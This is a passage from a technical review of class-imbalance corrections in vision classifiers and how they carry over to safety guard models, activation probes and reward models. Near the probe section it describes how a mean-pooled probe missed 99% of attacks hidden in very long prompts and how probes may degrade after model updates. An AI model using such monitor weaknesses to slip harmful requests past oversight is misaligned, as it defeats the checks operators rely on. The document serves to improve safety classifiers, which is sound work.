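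This is probably because the two optimisers set their step sizes differently. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, and a common class produces more of the gradients that lengthen its vector. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, which removes much of the difference between common and rare classes. The two networks had similar balanced errors, so a developer would not notice the difference from the error rate alone.

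Menon and colleagues didn't test language models, and the lengths of the weight vectors in a language model's final layer may follow another pattern. A developer can check by plotting these lengths against the class counts before normalising them.

Even under SGD, a poor choice of the strength $\tau$ can increase the error. On iNaturalist, the best strength lowered the balanced error, as shown earlier, but full normalisation raised it by 9 points, to 48.05%. When there is no validation data, Kang and colleagues suggest choosing $\tau$ by average class accuracy on the training set. This worked on ImageNet-LT, but on Places-LT it led to a $\tau$ of 0.6 instead of 0.8, and accuracy on the rarest classes was 25.3% instead of 31.8%.

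Weight normalisation is also poorly suited to a guard with two labels. Cross-entropy training changes the two classes' weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts, so they tend to end up about the same length, which leaves little to normalise. On an artificial two-class problem, Menon and colleagues found that weight normalisation increased the error at every strength they tried, while logit adjustment came close to the best possible result.

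### Retraining on data the network has already fitted

Many later papers improved the features and the classifier together, which made it hard to tell which change had helped. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition*, therefore compared classifiers on one set of frozen features, from a network trained with strong regularisation on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100:

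| Final layer | Common classes | Rare classes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.7% | 14.3% | 48.4% |
| Retrained with equal sampling | 78.7% | 14.3% | 48.4% |
| Learned scaling | 78.5% | 16.3% | 49.0% |
| Retrained with balanced softmax | 77.6% | 24.3% | 52.2% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 75.6% | 31.0% | 52.5% |
| Weight normalisation | 74.7% | 34.3% | 53.0% |
| Retrained with effective-number weights | 71.7% | 37.5% | 54.3% |

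Equal sampling gave exactly the same accuracy as the original layer in every group, which may be a copying mistake but could also be real. Lu and colleagues note that even simple models can fit this training set perfectly, in which case equal sampling, like class weights, may have little effect. Learned scaling, which also relies on equal sampling, gained almost nothing. Both methods worked well on ImageNet-LT, where plain networks are far from fitting the rare classes.

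Lu and colleagues' own method changes the training targets instead. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With $K$ classes and a smoothing value $\delta$, the targets become

$$\text{correct class: } 1 - \delta + \frac{\delta}{K}, \qquad \text{every other class: } \frac{\delta}{K}$$

Developers have long used label smoothing with $\delta$ around 0.1 or 0.2 to reduce overfitting. Lu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.98 or 0.99. With 100 classes and $\delta = 0.98$, the target probability is 2.98% for the correct class and 0.98% for each of the others. Sun, Lu and colleagues call this label over-smoothing in the published version (2025).

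Such odd targets can help because they limit how far apart the logits should be. With ordinary targets, the network can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the correct logit and the rest, which is easiest for common classes. With the smoothed targets, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\ln(2.98/0.98)$, or about 1.1, for every class. The method needs no class counts.

On the features in the table, over-smoothing reached 54.9%, 0.6 points more than effective-number weights. On ImageNet-LT it reached 54.4%, compared with 53.9% for the strongest earlier method that used similar compute. Lu and colleagues report the best of five runs, so gains this small may be partly luck.

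The features mattered at least as much as the choice of final layer. In the same paper, a plain network without the strong regularisation reached 41.6% on CIFAR-100. Over-smoothing its final layer raised that to 45.2%, still below the 48.4% that the regularised network reached with no rebalancing at all.

Lu and colleagues also qualify the finding that ordinary training gives the best features. A network trained with balanced softmax from the start reached 47.1% after its final layer was replaced in the same way, about 2 points more than the network with ordinary training. Kang and colleagues had compared sampling rules, not losses that adjust for class frequency.

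Retraining the final layer can also change how confident the classifier is. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* makes this point about two-stage training in general. Over-smoothing is an extreme case, because a network that fits its targets perfectly gives the correct class a probability of only 3%. An operator who relies on thresholds would have to set them again after retraining.

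### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

A developer who starts from a pretrained network such as CLIP has to decide how much of it to change. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing an image's features with those of a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat".

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, compared fine-tuning CLIP's whole image network with training only a final layer on its frozen features, using the logit-adjusted loss for both. Fine-tuning the whole network was less accurate, at 72.9% against 73.5% on ImageNet-LT and 46.4% against 48.5% on Places-LT.

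They repeated the ImageNet-LT comparison while averaging predictions over several altered versions of each test image, which raises accuracy a little. The overall scores of the two versions were then equal, but their results on rare classes were very different:

| What they trained | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CLIP as it is) | 69.2% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 68.3% |
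| Final layer only | 77.6% | 73.7% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| Whole network | 82.2% | 73.9% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| Arbitrary small share of weights | 80.9% | 76.9% | 72.2% | 77.8% |
| Small added modules (AdaptFormer) | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 78.3% |

Fine-tuning the whole network lowered accuracy on the rarest classes by 14 points compared with not training it at all, a drop that a developer looking only at overall accuracy would have missed.

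Shi and colleagues traced the loss to the features. Full fine-tuning separated the classes well, with features of different classes almost at right angles. But within rare classes, the distances between features no longer had the same distribution in training and test images. Presumably the network had fitted the few training images in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

Logit adjustment can't repair this. Writing $f$ for the features, the offset that the training loss should add to the logit of class $y$ is

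$$\log P_{\text{train}}(y) + \log \frac{P_{\text{train}}(f \mid y)}{P_{\text{test}}(f \mid y)}$$

The logit-adjusted loss includes only the first term. Full fine-tuning makes the second term matter for rare classes even when the photographs themselves come from the same source, and five images are too few to estimate it.

Training a small share of the weights avoids most of the damage. Accuracy was highest when Shi and colleagues trained between about 0.1% and 2% of them, and it tended to fall as the share grew further. Choosing these weights arbitrarily worked almost as well as the best purpose-built method, so the number of trainable weights seems to matter more than which ones they are. Their full method, LIFT, trains 0.62 million parameters for 10 epochs on ImageNet-LT.

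A frozen network still needs a correction for class frequency. A classifier trained on CLIP's frozen features with an ordinary loss was 13.8% accurate on the rarest classes. Adding a few trainable weights raised accuracy on those classes to 33.7%, and switching to the logit-adjusted loss raised it to 61.7%. Initializing the final layer with CLIP's features for the class names, instead of random weights, raised it to 71.5%.

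Later training can also repair much of the damage. BALLAD, an earlier method, fine-tunes all of CLIP, then freezes it and trains a small added layer on resampled data. It reached 69.8% on the rarest classes, close to the 71.5% that LIFT reached without averaging, though it trained about 240 times as many parameters.

LIFT benefits from CLIP's broad pre-training on everyday objects. On iNaturalist, CLIP can usually tell broad groups of organisms apart but does poorly on individual species. Shi and colleagues reached 79.1% accuracy on that dataset with 4.75 million trainable parameters, compared with 77.7% for a smaller version. The best amount of fine-tuning therefore probably depends on how well pre-training covered the rare cases.

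### Reserving some weights for rare classes

Freezing protects features from the second stage of training. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing*, instead train everything at once but set aside part of the network for rare classes. They write each weight matrix as a sum

$$W = W^{g} + BA$$

where $W^g$ is a full matrix for general use, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices whose product has far fewer free parameters. Nothing in this formula favours rare classes. An extra term in the loss does that, by penalising the amount by which $BA$ changes the logits:

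$$\text{penalty}(x, y) = \pi_y \,\big\| z(x) - z^{g}(x) \big\|^2$$

Here $z(x)$ are the logits of the full network, $z^g(x)$ are the logits without $BA$, and $\pi_y$ is the class prior. On Places-LT, the penalty for changing the logits of an image from the largest class is 996 times the penalty for an image from the smallest class, so $BA$ can change predictions for rare classes with little penalty. The penalty starts at zero, peaks halfway through training and returns to zero. After training, the developer adds $BA$ to $W^g$, so the network is no larger or slower than before.

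Combined with logit adjustment, this method raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 50.5% to 51.2% at an imbalance ratio of 100. On Places-LT, overall accuracy rose from 38.4% to 39.5%; it rose 3.2 points on rare classes and fell 2.5 on common ones. Training on CIFAR-100 took 21 minutes instead of 14. When Luo and colleagues kept the extra matrices but dropped the penalty, the benefit disappeared, so it doesn't come from the additional parameters. The gains are modest and much smaller than those from starting with CLIP.

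### Retraining the last layer against misleading attributes

In the work on rare classes, the original final layer favoured common classes. A final layer can also give too much weight to attributes that usually accompany a label. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested whether a network that relies on such an attribute has still learned the features it should use.

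Kirichenko and colleagues' main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the usual version, 95% of the training birds have the matching background. They also made a version in which all of them do. A network trained on that version had a worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, of only 38.4%. This rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, so the network had learned to recognise the birds but relied on the background when there was one.

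To fix this, they train a new final layer on a small set in which every combination is equally common. They keep all the examples from the smallest group, draw equally many from each other group, and average the results over ten random draws. Unlike Kang and colleagues, they balance groups instead of classes, penalise large weights and use held-out data. Retraining on the original training data worked less well, perhaps because the network had already fitted those examples, which is also why equal sampling failed on CIFAR-100.

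| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The last dataset is the closest to a safety classifier. A fine-tuned BERT labels online comments as toxic or neutral, and the groups combine these labels with mentions of identities such as "Muslim" or "female". Retraining the final layer raised accuracy on the worst group by 14.5 points but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network while giving more weight to the groups where it does worst, had nearly the same worst-group accuracy (69.9%) and a slightly better average (88.9%).

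The method needs held-out examples labelled by group, so it can't correct for an attribute that nobody has identified. It also can't add features that the network never learned. In one artificial test, Kirichenko and colleagues paired each picture of a car or truck with a handwritten digit that always matched the type of vehicle. The network learned the digits so readily that a new final layer could not tell the vehicles apart well. A new final layer could do so when as few as 1% of the training pictures broke the pattern.

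In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group while the classifier remains susceptible to misleading attributes. An ImageNet test by Kirichenko and colleagues shows roughly how much a new final layer can change. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary network classified it by shape 21% of the time. Retraining the network's last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

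## What carries over to safety classifiers

Vision networks mostly learned their best features from data in natural proportions, and researchers could make much of the correction for rare classes afterwards, by adjusting the final layer or the decision threshold. Developers who fine-tune a guard model similarly choose between keeping all their safe examples, which far outnumber the harmful ones, and balancing the two labels first.

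### Balancing by discarding safe prompts

Chu and colleagues tried both. Their guard, TWGuard, is a version of Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned to recognise harmful prompts in Taiwanese usage. The original Llama Guard 3 often misses local slang, and about 69% of the harmful prompts it missed were phrased as gossipy questions, a convention of Taiwanese internet forums that can make an insult look like a request for information.

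The main version of TWGuard learned from 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe. A second version learned from 2,336 prompts, half of them unsafe, and a third from a still smaller balanced set without machine-written examples. The test set had 665 prompts, a fifth of them unsafe. The rates reported for the fine-tuned versions work out to these counts:

| Training data | Recall | False positive rate | AUPRC | Misses (of 133) | False alarms (of 532) |
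|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama Guard 3) | 56.4% | 2.6% | 0.654 | 58 | 14 |
| 16,267 prompts, 7.18% unsafe | 94.0% | 0.2% | 0.970 | 8 | 1 |
| 2,336 prompts, 50% unsafe | 96.2% | 0.9% | 0.950 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,078 prompts, 49.6% unsafe | 97.7% | 1.7% | 0.952 | 3 | 9 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that keeping the natural class distribution helps a guard avoid false alarms, and they describe the drop from 0.9% to 0.2% as roughly fivefold. But this is a drop from five false alarms to one. If the two guards were equally prone to false alarms, six false alarms would split at least this unevenly between them about 22% of the time. The guards also made almost the same number of errors in total, nine and ten.

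The two training sets also differ in size. Both contain about 1,168 unsafe prompts, so the balanced set is the larger one with some 13,900 safe prompts removed. If both guards were trained for one pass in batches of 32, the balanced one got about 73 updates instead of 508. Its extra false alarms could come from the proportions, from seeing fewer kinds of safe prompt, or from shorter training. To separate these explanations, one would train another guard on all 16,267 prompts and repeat or reweight the unsafe ones until the two labels counted equally.

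Some extra false alarms are expected from Bayes' rule. Raising the unsafe share of the training data from 7.18% to 50% increases a well-calibrated guard's log-odds that a prompt is unsafe by about 2.6 for every prompt, and a higher threshold would undo that. AUPRC doesn't depend on the threshold, and it is still higher with the larger training set (0.970 versus 0.950). The discarded safe prompts may therefore have been useful for training, though with 133 unsafe test prompts, a gap of this size could also be chance.

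The 7.18% isn't very natural either. Chu and colleagues matched it to an earlier dataset of user conversations. In their own chat logs, automatic screening followed by human annotation found 48 unsafe prompts among 21,012 (0.23%). The screening probably missed some, but the training set still likely has a much higher share of harmful prompts than the traffic it came from. The experiment therefore compares moderate enrichment with full balance, and provides little evidence about training on data with about 0.2% harmful prompts.

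The table clearly shows that local examples help. Fine-tuning on as few as 1,078 prompts cut misses from 58 to 3, a much larger change than any difference between the fine-tuned versions.

### Six corrections for rare harmful responses

Mishra and colleagues compared corrections for class imbalance without shrinking every training set. About 3.7% of their prompt-response pairs are harmful. They fine-tuned each of five classifiers in six ways: with the standard loss, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, oversampling combined with weights, and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling both raised the share of harmful pairs to 20%.

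These are the strategies they selected, with the AUPRC on test pairs when the classifier could read both prompt and response:

| Classifier | Selected strategy | AUPRC before fine-tuning | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 injection detector | Standard loss | 0.076 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.357 | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.252 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.615 | 0.685 |
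| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.099 | 0.706 |

Each of four strategies worked best for at least one of the five classifiers. Mishra and colleagues write that plain fine-tuning does not work well under this imbalance, yet the standard loss worked best for the DeBERTa detector. That detector did about as well as the three classifiers trained with oversampling or focal loss, and the confidence intervals of all four overlap. Llama Guard 3, trained with the weighted loss, did much better, but it is also a different model, so the loss may not be the reason.

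The selection was noisy. Mishra and colleagues picked the strategy with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to choose between strategies within two percentage points of each other. The validation set has about 190 harmful pairs, so two points is about four pairs, and a recall near 75% has a standard error of about three points. Another random split could easily have changed the order of several strategies. Putting recall first may also favour a correction that merely makes the classifier flag more, which lowering the threshold would do without any correction.

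The paper reports test results only for the winning strategies, so readers can't tell how much the weighted loss improved on the standard loss for Llama Guard 3. The code and data are public, so someone else could run the full comparison, and it would be worth doing.

Undersampling, the nearest equivalent to TWGuard's balanced set, was not the best method for any of the five. To make 20% of the training pairs harmful, it has to discard about 24,000 of the 28,600 safe ones. Oversampling keeps every safe pair and repeats each harmful pair six or seven times per pass, well below the 23 repetitions that equal sampling gives the rarest classes in ImageNet-LT. Five results are weak evidence, but they fit the evidence from vision that balancing data by discarding some of it hurts performance.

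*Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* starts from a similar doubt about a universal fix.

That 2026 paper splits the detection of offensive posts into three subtasks, with imbalance ratios of about 2, 7.5 and 6. It chooses either a weighted loss or focal loss for each subtask separately, on the grounds that one loss is unlikely to suit all three.

None of the six strategies defers its class weights, but fine-tuning already resembles the second stage of deferred reweighting, because the network starts with features learned elsewhere and training changes them fairly little. Fine-tuning is also usually short, about one pass over the data for TWGuard, so the effect of class weights has little time to fade. Deferral therefore probably helps a pre-trained guard less than it helped networks trained from scratch.

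A guard's input mattered more than most of these choices. For the four classifiers other than Llama Guard 3, giving them the response as well as the prompt raised AUPRC from 0.38–0.51 to 0.65–0.71. The first 30% of the response was enough to reach about 85–95% of the full-response AUPRC.

The share of harmful responses also depends on the chat model that the guard protects, ranging from 1.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to 6.2% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, only 18 drew one from all seven. If Llama Guard 3 had the same recall and false positive rate on each model as on the whole test set, about 84% of its flags would be correct for Gemma but only 55% for Qwen, so a correction fitted to the pooled data would not suit either model.

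### Fourteen overlapping harm categories

A guard with many harm categories is closer to the vision benchmarks, because some categories have far fewer examples than others and each has its own logit. Ovalle and colleagues' Iris Content Guard has 14 categories. Unlike photographs in ImageNet-LT, its inputs can belong to several categories at once, so a request for help with a scam may count as both fraud and illegal activity.

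Iris therefore doesn't use a softmax, which would make the categories compete for a total probability of 1. It gives each category $c$ an independent score $s_c$ between 0 and 1. The loss for one record adds up a separate yes-or-no loss for each category:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c=1}^{14} m_c \big[\, y_c \log s_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-s_c) \,\big]$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 if the record violates category $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The mask $m_c$ is 1 if training has a target for that category and 0 if it has none, in which case the category drops out of the loss.

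A panel of language models labelled 60,361 records and named the categories that each harmful one violated. The difficulty is how to treat the categories the panel didn't name. Treating them all as negative would penalize the model for classifying a scam as illegal when the panel named only the scam category. It would also give rare categories far more negative examples than positive ones. If 100 of 10,000 harmful records concerned nuclear weapons, the other 9,900 would push the nuclear score down, 99 for every record that pushed it up.

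Ovalle and colleagues set the targets as follows:

- A safe record is negative in all 14 categories.
- A harmful record is positive in the categories that the panel named.
- It is negative in at most one other category, which must be one that seldom occurs together with those named. They call this a "far zero".
- Its remaining categories have no target, so the mask removes them.
- No category may have more far zeros than positives.

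In the example, the nuclear category would get at most 100 negatives from other harmful records instead of 9,900. This serves the same purpose as balanced softmax, but by choosing the negatives rather than shifting logits. The mask also handles missing labels, a problem ImageNet-LT doesn't have.

The cap addresses only part of the imbalance. Every safe record still counts as a negative in every category, so a rare category can have many more negatives than positives. Iris also trained on another 106,978 records without panel labels. Larger teacher models supplied a probability for each category in these records. Far zeros therefore affect at most 36% of the training records.

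The recipe is sensible and easy to copy, though the evidence for it is indirect. The finished classifier did well against seven other open models, but those models also differ in architecture, teacher and training data, so the comparison can't show how much the far zeros contributed. The natural test would be to train a version with every unmarked category as a negative.

The category results do support keeping separate scores. With a single threshold that flagged 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 88.3% of harmful requests about coercive control (which includes grooming) but, as noted earlier, a far smaller share of those about chemical weapons. Scores for neighbouring categories also caught some harmful requests that a category's own score missed. Iris caught 86.5% of harmful requests for sexual content when any of the 14 scores could trigger a flag, and 74.0% when only the sexual-content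 score could.

An operator can therefore lower the threshold for chemical weapons alone. Ovalle and colleagues suggest separate thresholds and review actions for different kinds of harm.

### Probes and adapters on language models

The training of probes, which are already in practical use, closely resembles decoupled training. The language model learns the features during its own training and is then frozen, and only the small classifier is trained on safety labels. If the probe uses the chat model's own activations, obtaining them takes no extra computation. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that a probe adds about 4 milliseconds of delay, compared with 50 to 90 for a separate guard model on the same graphics card.

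A frozen language model's features seem to contain much of the information a safety classifier needs. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a probe with 12.6 million parameters on the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its F1 score on the Aegis 2.0 benchmark was 83.5%, compared with 81.9% for WildGuard and 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. On BeaverTails it scored 82.7%, below WildGuard's 84.4%. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also reports probes that outperform Llama Guard 3 and two prompted OpenAI models.

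These comparisons somewhat favor the probes. Khatri and colleagues trained their probes on each benchmark's own training data and took the rival scores from other papers. *Beyond Linear Probes* includes a similar caveat that the rivals were not tuned to its data. The benchmarks also contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. About 54% of the Aegis test requests are harmful by Ovalle and colleagues' count. At that share, the probe's precision of 85.8% and recall of 81.4% imply that it flags about 16% of safe prompts. If 1% of prompts were harmful, only about one flag in twenty would be correct.

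An earlier layer may give a classifier better features than the final layer. When Ovalle and colleagues fitted simple probes at every depth of the 32-layer model from which they built Iris, the probe at layer 18 did better than the one at layer 32. On requests, the normalised area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 10% was 0.770 at layer 18 and 0.696 at layer 32. They then cut the model off at layer 18 and fine-tuned everything that remained, so they used frozen features only to choose the depth.

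Developers often train the small classifier on balanced data. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used about 11,000 nearly balanced examples. The worked example in *Undercurrent* (2026), a tool for running probes on live models, uses 2,000 online comments split evenly between toxic and harmless. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, trained on more attacks (1,969) than ordinary prompts (1,206).

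Training on this mixture is fine for learning a boundary, but the scores then need the correction for live class frequencies described earlier. If one live message in a thousand is an attack, a score of 99% that is well calibrated for this mixture corrects to about 6%.

Kramár and colleagues make this correction implicitly, by choosing the threshold afterwards by weighted cost. They first gave misses a weight of 1, found that the probes missed too many attacks, and raised the weight to 5. For the probe they selected, this cut missed short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% but raised false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. The reweighting could also have changed which of 100 training runs they kept, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference.

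A simple probe can still fail almost completely on a kind of input it hasn't seen. Kramár and colleagues trained mostly on short prompts and then hid attacks in prompts of up to a million tokens. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, presumably because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. A probe that takes the highest score over short windows missed 3%. Another design, trained directly on long prompts, missed 1.3%, but this training took 22 times the resources.

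Correcting for class frequency would not have fixed the linear probe, because the harmful prompts themselves had changed. The probe results also limit the vision finding that a single final layer works better than a deeper classifier. That finding came from classes with a handful of images each, while Kramár and colleagues had well over a thousand examples per label and had to combine many tokens into one score. In their setting, the more elaborate probes clearly performed better.

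A probe can also be used with a larger model. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's classification when its score was extreme and passed the uncertain 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower test error than either model alone, though the error bars are wide.

Adapters are a compromise between freezing the features and retraining them. TWGuard uses LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network, and Mishra and colleagues used a version of it for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. In the vision experiments, training a small share of the weights protected the rarest classes, while full fine-tuning damaged them. The same may well hold for rare kinds of harm, but these guards' overall scores can't show whether it does. Anyone fine-tuning a whole guard should compare its recall on each rare category before and after.

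One weakness of probes, which a separate guard avoids, is that they depend on a chat model that its developers keep changing, for instance by fine-tuning it or storing its weights at lower precision. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier work had not systematically tested whether frozen probes stay reliable after such routine changes.

### Setting the threshold on realistic traffic

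How well a threshold works depends on the safe examples used to set it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* tests ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the safe examples were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were harmless prompts that look dangerous. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in every combination, so a guard model can avoid this problem.

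A prompt's length can affect a safety classifier as much as its topic. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones at the same threshold. An operator who had checked it only on short prompts would have expected it to be usable.

Default thresholds deserve the same suspicion. At its default of 0.5, Iris flagged 11.6% of the safe requests in its developers' own benchmark, which deliberately includes borderline cases. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

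### A working recipe

The evidence on guards is thinner than the evidence on photographs, but it supports much the same order of work:

1. Start from a pre-trained language model or an existing guard, and keep all the varied safe examples that the budget allows. If the harmful ones are very rare, add more of them before throwing safe ones away.
2. Label harm by category where possible. Let categories overlap, mask those whose labels are unknown, and limit how many negatives a rare category receives from other kinds of harm.
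3. Train with the standard loss first. If the guard ranks rare harm poorly, try mild oversampling or a weighted loss, for example with harmful inputs at 20%. Choose a new threshold for each version before comparing them, and repeat close comparisons with different random seeds.
4. Set the final threshold on separate data with the lengths, languages and harmless near-misses of live traffic. Use a cap on false alarms or explicit costs, and set separate thresholds for categories where a miss is especially serious.
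5. Check the threshold again whenever the traffic or the protected chat model changes. For a probe, an update to the chat model may mean retraining the probe as well.

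## What carries over to reward models

Most corrections for imbalance need a rare label, and a preference pair doesn't have one. Take a prompt $x$ with two responses, $a$ and $b$. If the judge preferred $a$, the developer can list the pair in either order, and the correct label is "first" in one order and "second" in the other. With random order, each label has a prior of one half, so the shift that logit adjustment makes between them is

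$$\log \tfrac{1}{2} - \log \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$$

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the predicted log-odds that $a$ beats $b$ are $r(x,a) - r(x,b)$. These change sign when the responses swap places, so they cannot include a constant that favours one label.

### Offsets that cancel and offsets that don't

A rare kind of prompt might still seem to need an offset of its own. Suppose 1% of prompts are in Welsh, and a developer adds an amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response to them. The difference between two responses becomes

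$$\big[r(x,a) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,b) + c(x)\big] = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$$

Adding the same offset to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the loss nor the ranking, because the offset cancels when two responses are compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, proves this for any offset that depends only on the prompt. It also proves that such an offset leaves the best policy unchanged under the usual reinforcement learning objective, which penalises drift from the starting model. If a reward model does badly on Welsh, the problem is therefore how it orders Welsh responses, and only better features or more Welsh comparisons can fix that.

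An offset that depends on the response doesn't cancel. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use one against length bias, the tendency of reward models to favour longer answers regardless of quality. They train small reward models, one for each criterion of a good answer, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{preferred}) - r(x, \text{rejected}) - \rho\,\Delta\text{len}\big)$$

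where $\Delta\text{len}$ is the preferred response's length minus the rejected one's. They subtract the same term again when they use the scores.

A sufficiently flexible model could undo this correction by learning scores that are higher by $\rho$ times the length, so that the later subtraction restores the ordinary scores. A closer analogue of the logit-adjusted loss would add a length bonus to each score during training and leave it out afterwards, so that the learned score no longer has to account for length. Zhang and colleagues did get worse results with $\rho = 0$, so their term has some effect in practice, perhaps because training ends before the scores have fully adapted.

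### One output, so no class norms

The final layer of a reward model usually has a single output, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The score is $w \cdot h(x,a) + b$, where $h$ represents the features of the prompt and response together. The constant $b$ cancels when two scores are compared. Rescaling $w$ multiplies every score gap by the same factor, which changes the model's confidence but not its rankings. Weight normalisation and learned scaling therefore have nothing to rebalance, because there is only one weight vector.

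Retraining the direction of $w$ is still possible. With frozen features, the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a logistic regression on the difference $h(x,a) - h(x,b)$. A developer could fit it on pairs balanced by topic or attribute, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with birds and backgrounds. Nobody appears to have tested this on preference data. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) trains only the final layer of a reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B, but it tests a penalty that pushes weights to zero and does not rebalance the data.

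It may also work less well for reward models than for photographs. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the features that should matter only if they predict the label with much less noise than the misleading features do. A bird's shape meets this condition, but an answer's correctness may not, because annotators can misjudge correctness but can easily see length. Pre-training might compensate, since a language model already has features related to correctness before it sees any preferences.

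Deferred reweighting also seems untested on preference data. The closest precedent for changing the emphasis late in training is in *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a language model. Cohere trained its reward model on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then on 350,000 high-quality pairs at a lower learning rate. Showing whether the order matters would require a comparison with mixing the two sets from the start.

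### Reward models that do have classes

Some reward models learn from labels on single responses, and one of those labels can be rare. *LaSeR* (2025) trains a language model to solve maths problems and, with one extra token, to score its own solutions, with a target of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The share of correct solutions changes as the model improves, so the method recomputes class weights at every step to give each class half of the total weight. If 80% of a batch is correct, each correct solution gets a weight of 0.625 and each incorrect one a weight of 2.5.

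The paper reports that these weights made the model's checking more balanced. The complete method, using a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 79.6% on a combined measure of accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. A separate 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.0% on the same solutions.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback also has a class prior. Methods for such data compare each response's score with a reference point $\delta$, which doesn't cancel because there is no second response. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapt a language model to one user by treating that user's texts as positive examples and other people's far more numerous texts as negative ones. They point out that a reference point averaged over the whole batch drifts toward the larger class.

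Suppose positive examples average a score of 2 and negative ones −2. $\delta$ is 0 when there are equal numbers of each, but it falls to −1.6 when there are nine negatives for each positive. A typical negative example then scores only 0.4 below $\delta$. Ma and colleagues keep a separate running average for each class and use the midpoint of the two averages, which stays at 0 regardless of the ratio of positives to negatives.

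### Learning which pairs to weight

Ordinary preference pairs may include few examples of some kinds of prompt or response attribute, or few judgments from some groups of people. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) argues that rare kinds of preference get too little training signal, which leaves a reward model overconfident and inconsistent on them. Resampling and reweighting still apply, but to these slices of the data instead of classes. The effect of class weights tends to fade once a network fits all its training data, but this should matter less for a reward model that makes one pass over noisy comparisons.

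The best evidence comes from Driss and colleagues, who learn a weight for every pair instead of setting weights by frequency. They need a small, trusted set of pairs from the domain they care about, called the target set. The method then works as follows:

1. Give every training pair a weight of 1 and train the reward model for a while.
2. Calculate how a small change in each pair's weight would have changed the loss on the target set, by tracing derivatives back through the training steps.
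3. Raise the weights that would lower the target loss, and reduce those that would increase it.
4. Repeat over several training runs.

The main training set has 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The target set has 6,796 comparisons in maths, science and coding, labelled by people with relevant expertise or from verified solutions. Another 6,796 serve as the test set. A reward model with half a billion parameters had a test loss of 0.6631 without weights on the training comparisons and 0.5572 with them. Guessing 50% for every pair gives a loss of 0.693, so the model trained without weights was barely better than guessing by this measure. In a separate comparison, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, while the best method for discarding unhelpful pairs reached 0.619.

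Driss and colleagues tested whether the target pairs would have been more useful as ordinary training data. At every budget they tried, setting aside 250 pairs as the target and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them. A few hundred carefully labelled pairs from a rare domain may therefore be more useful as a target than as extra training data.

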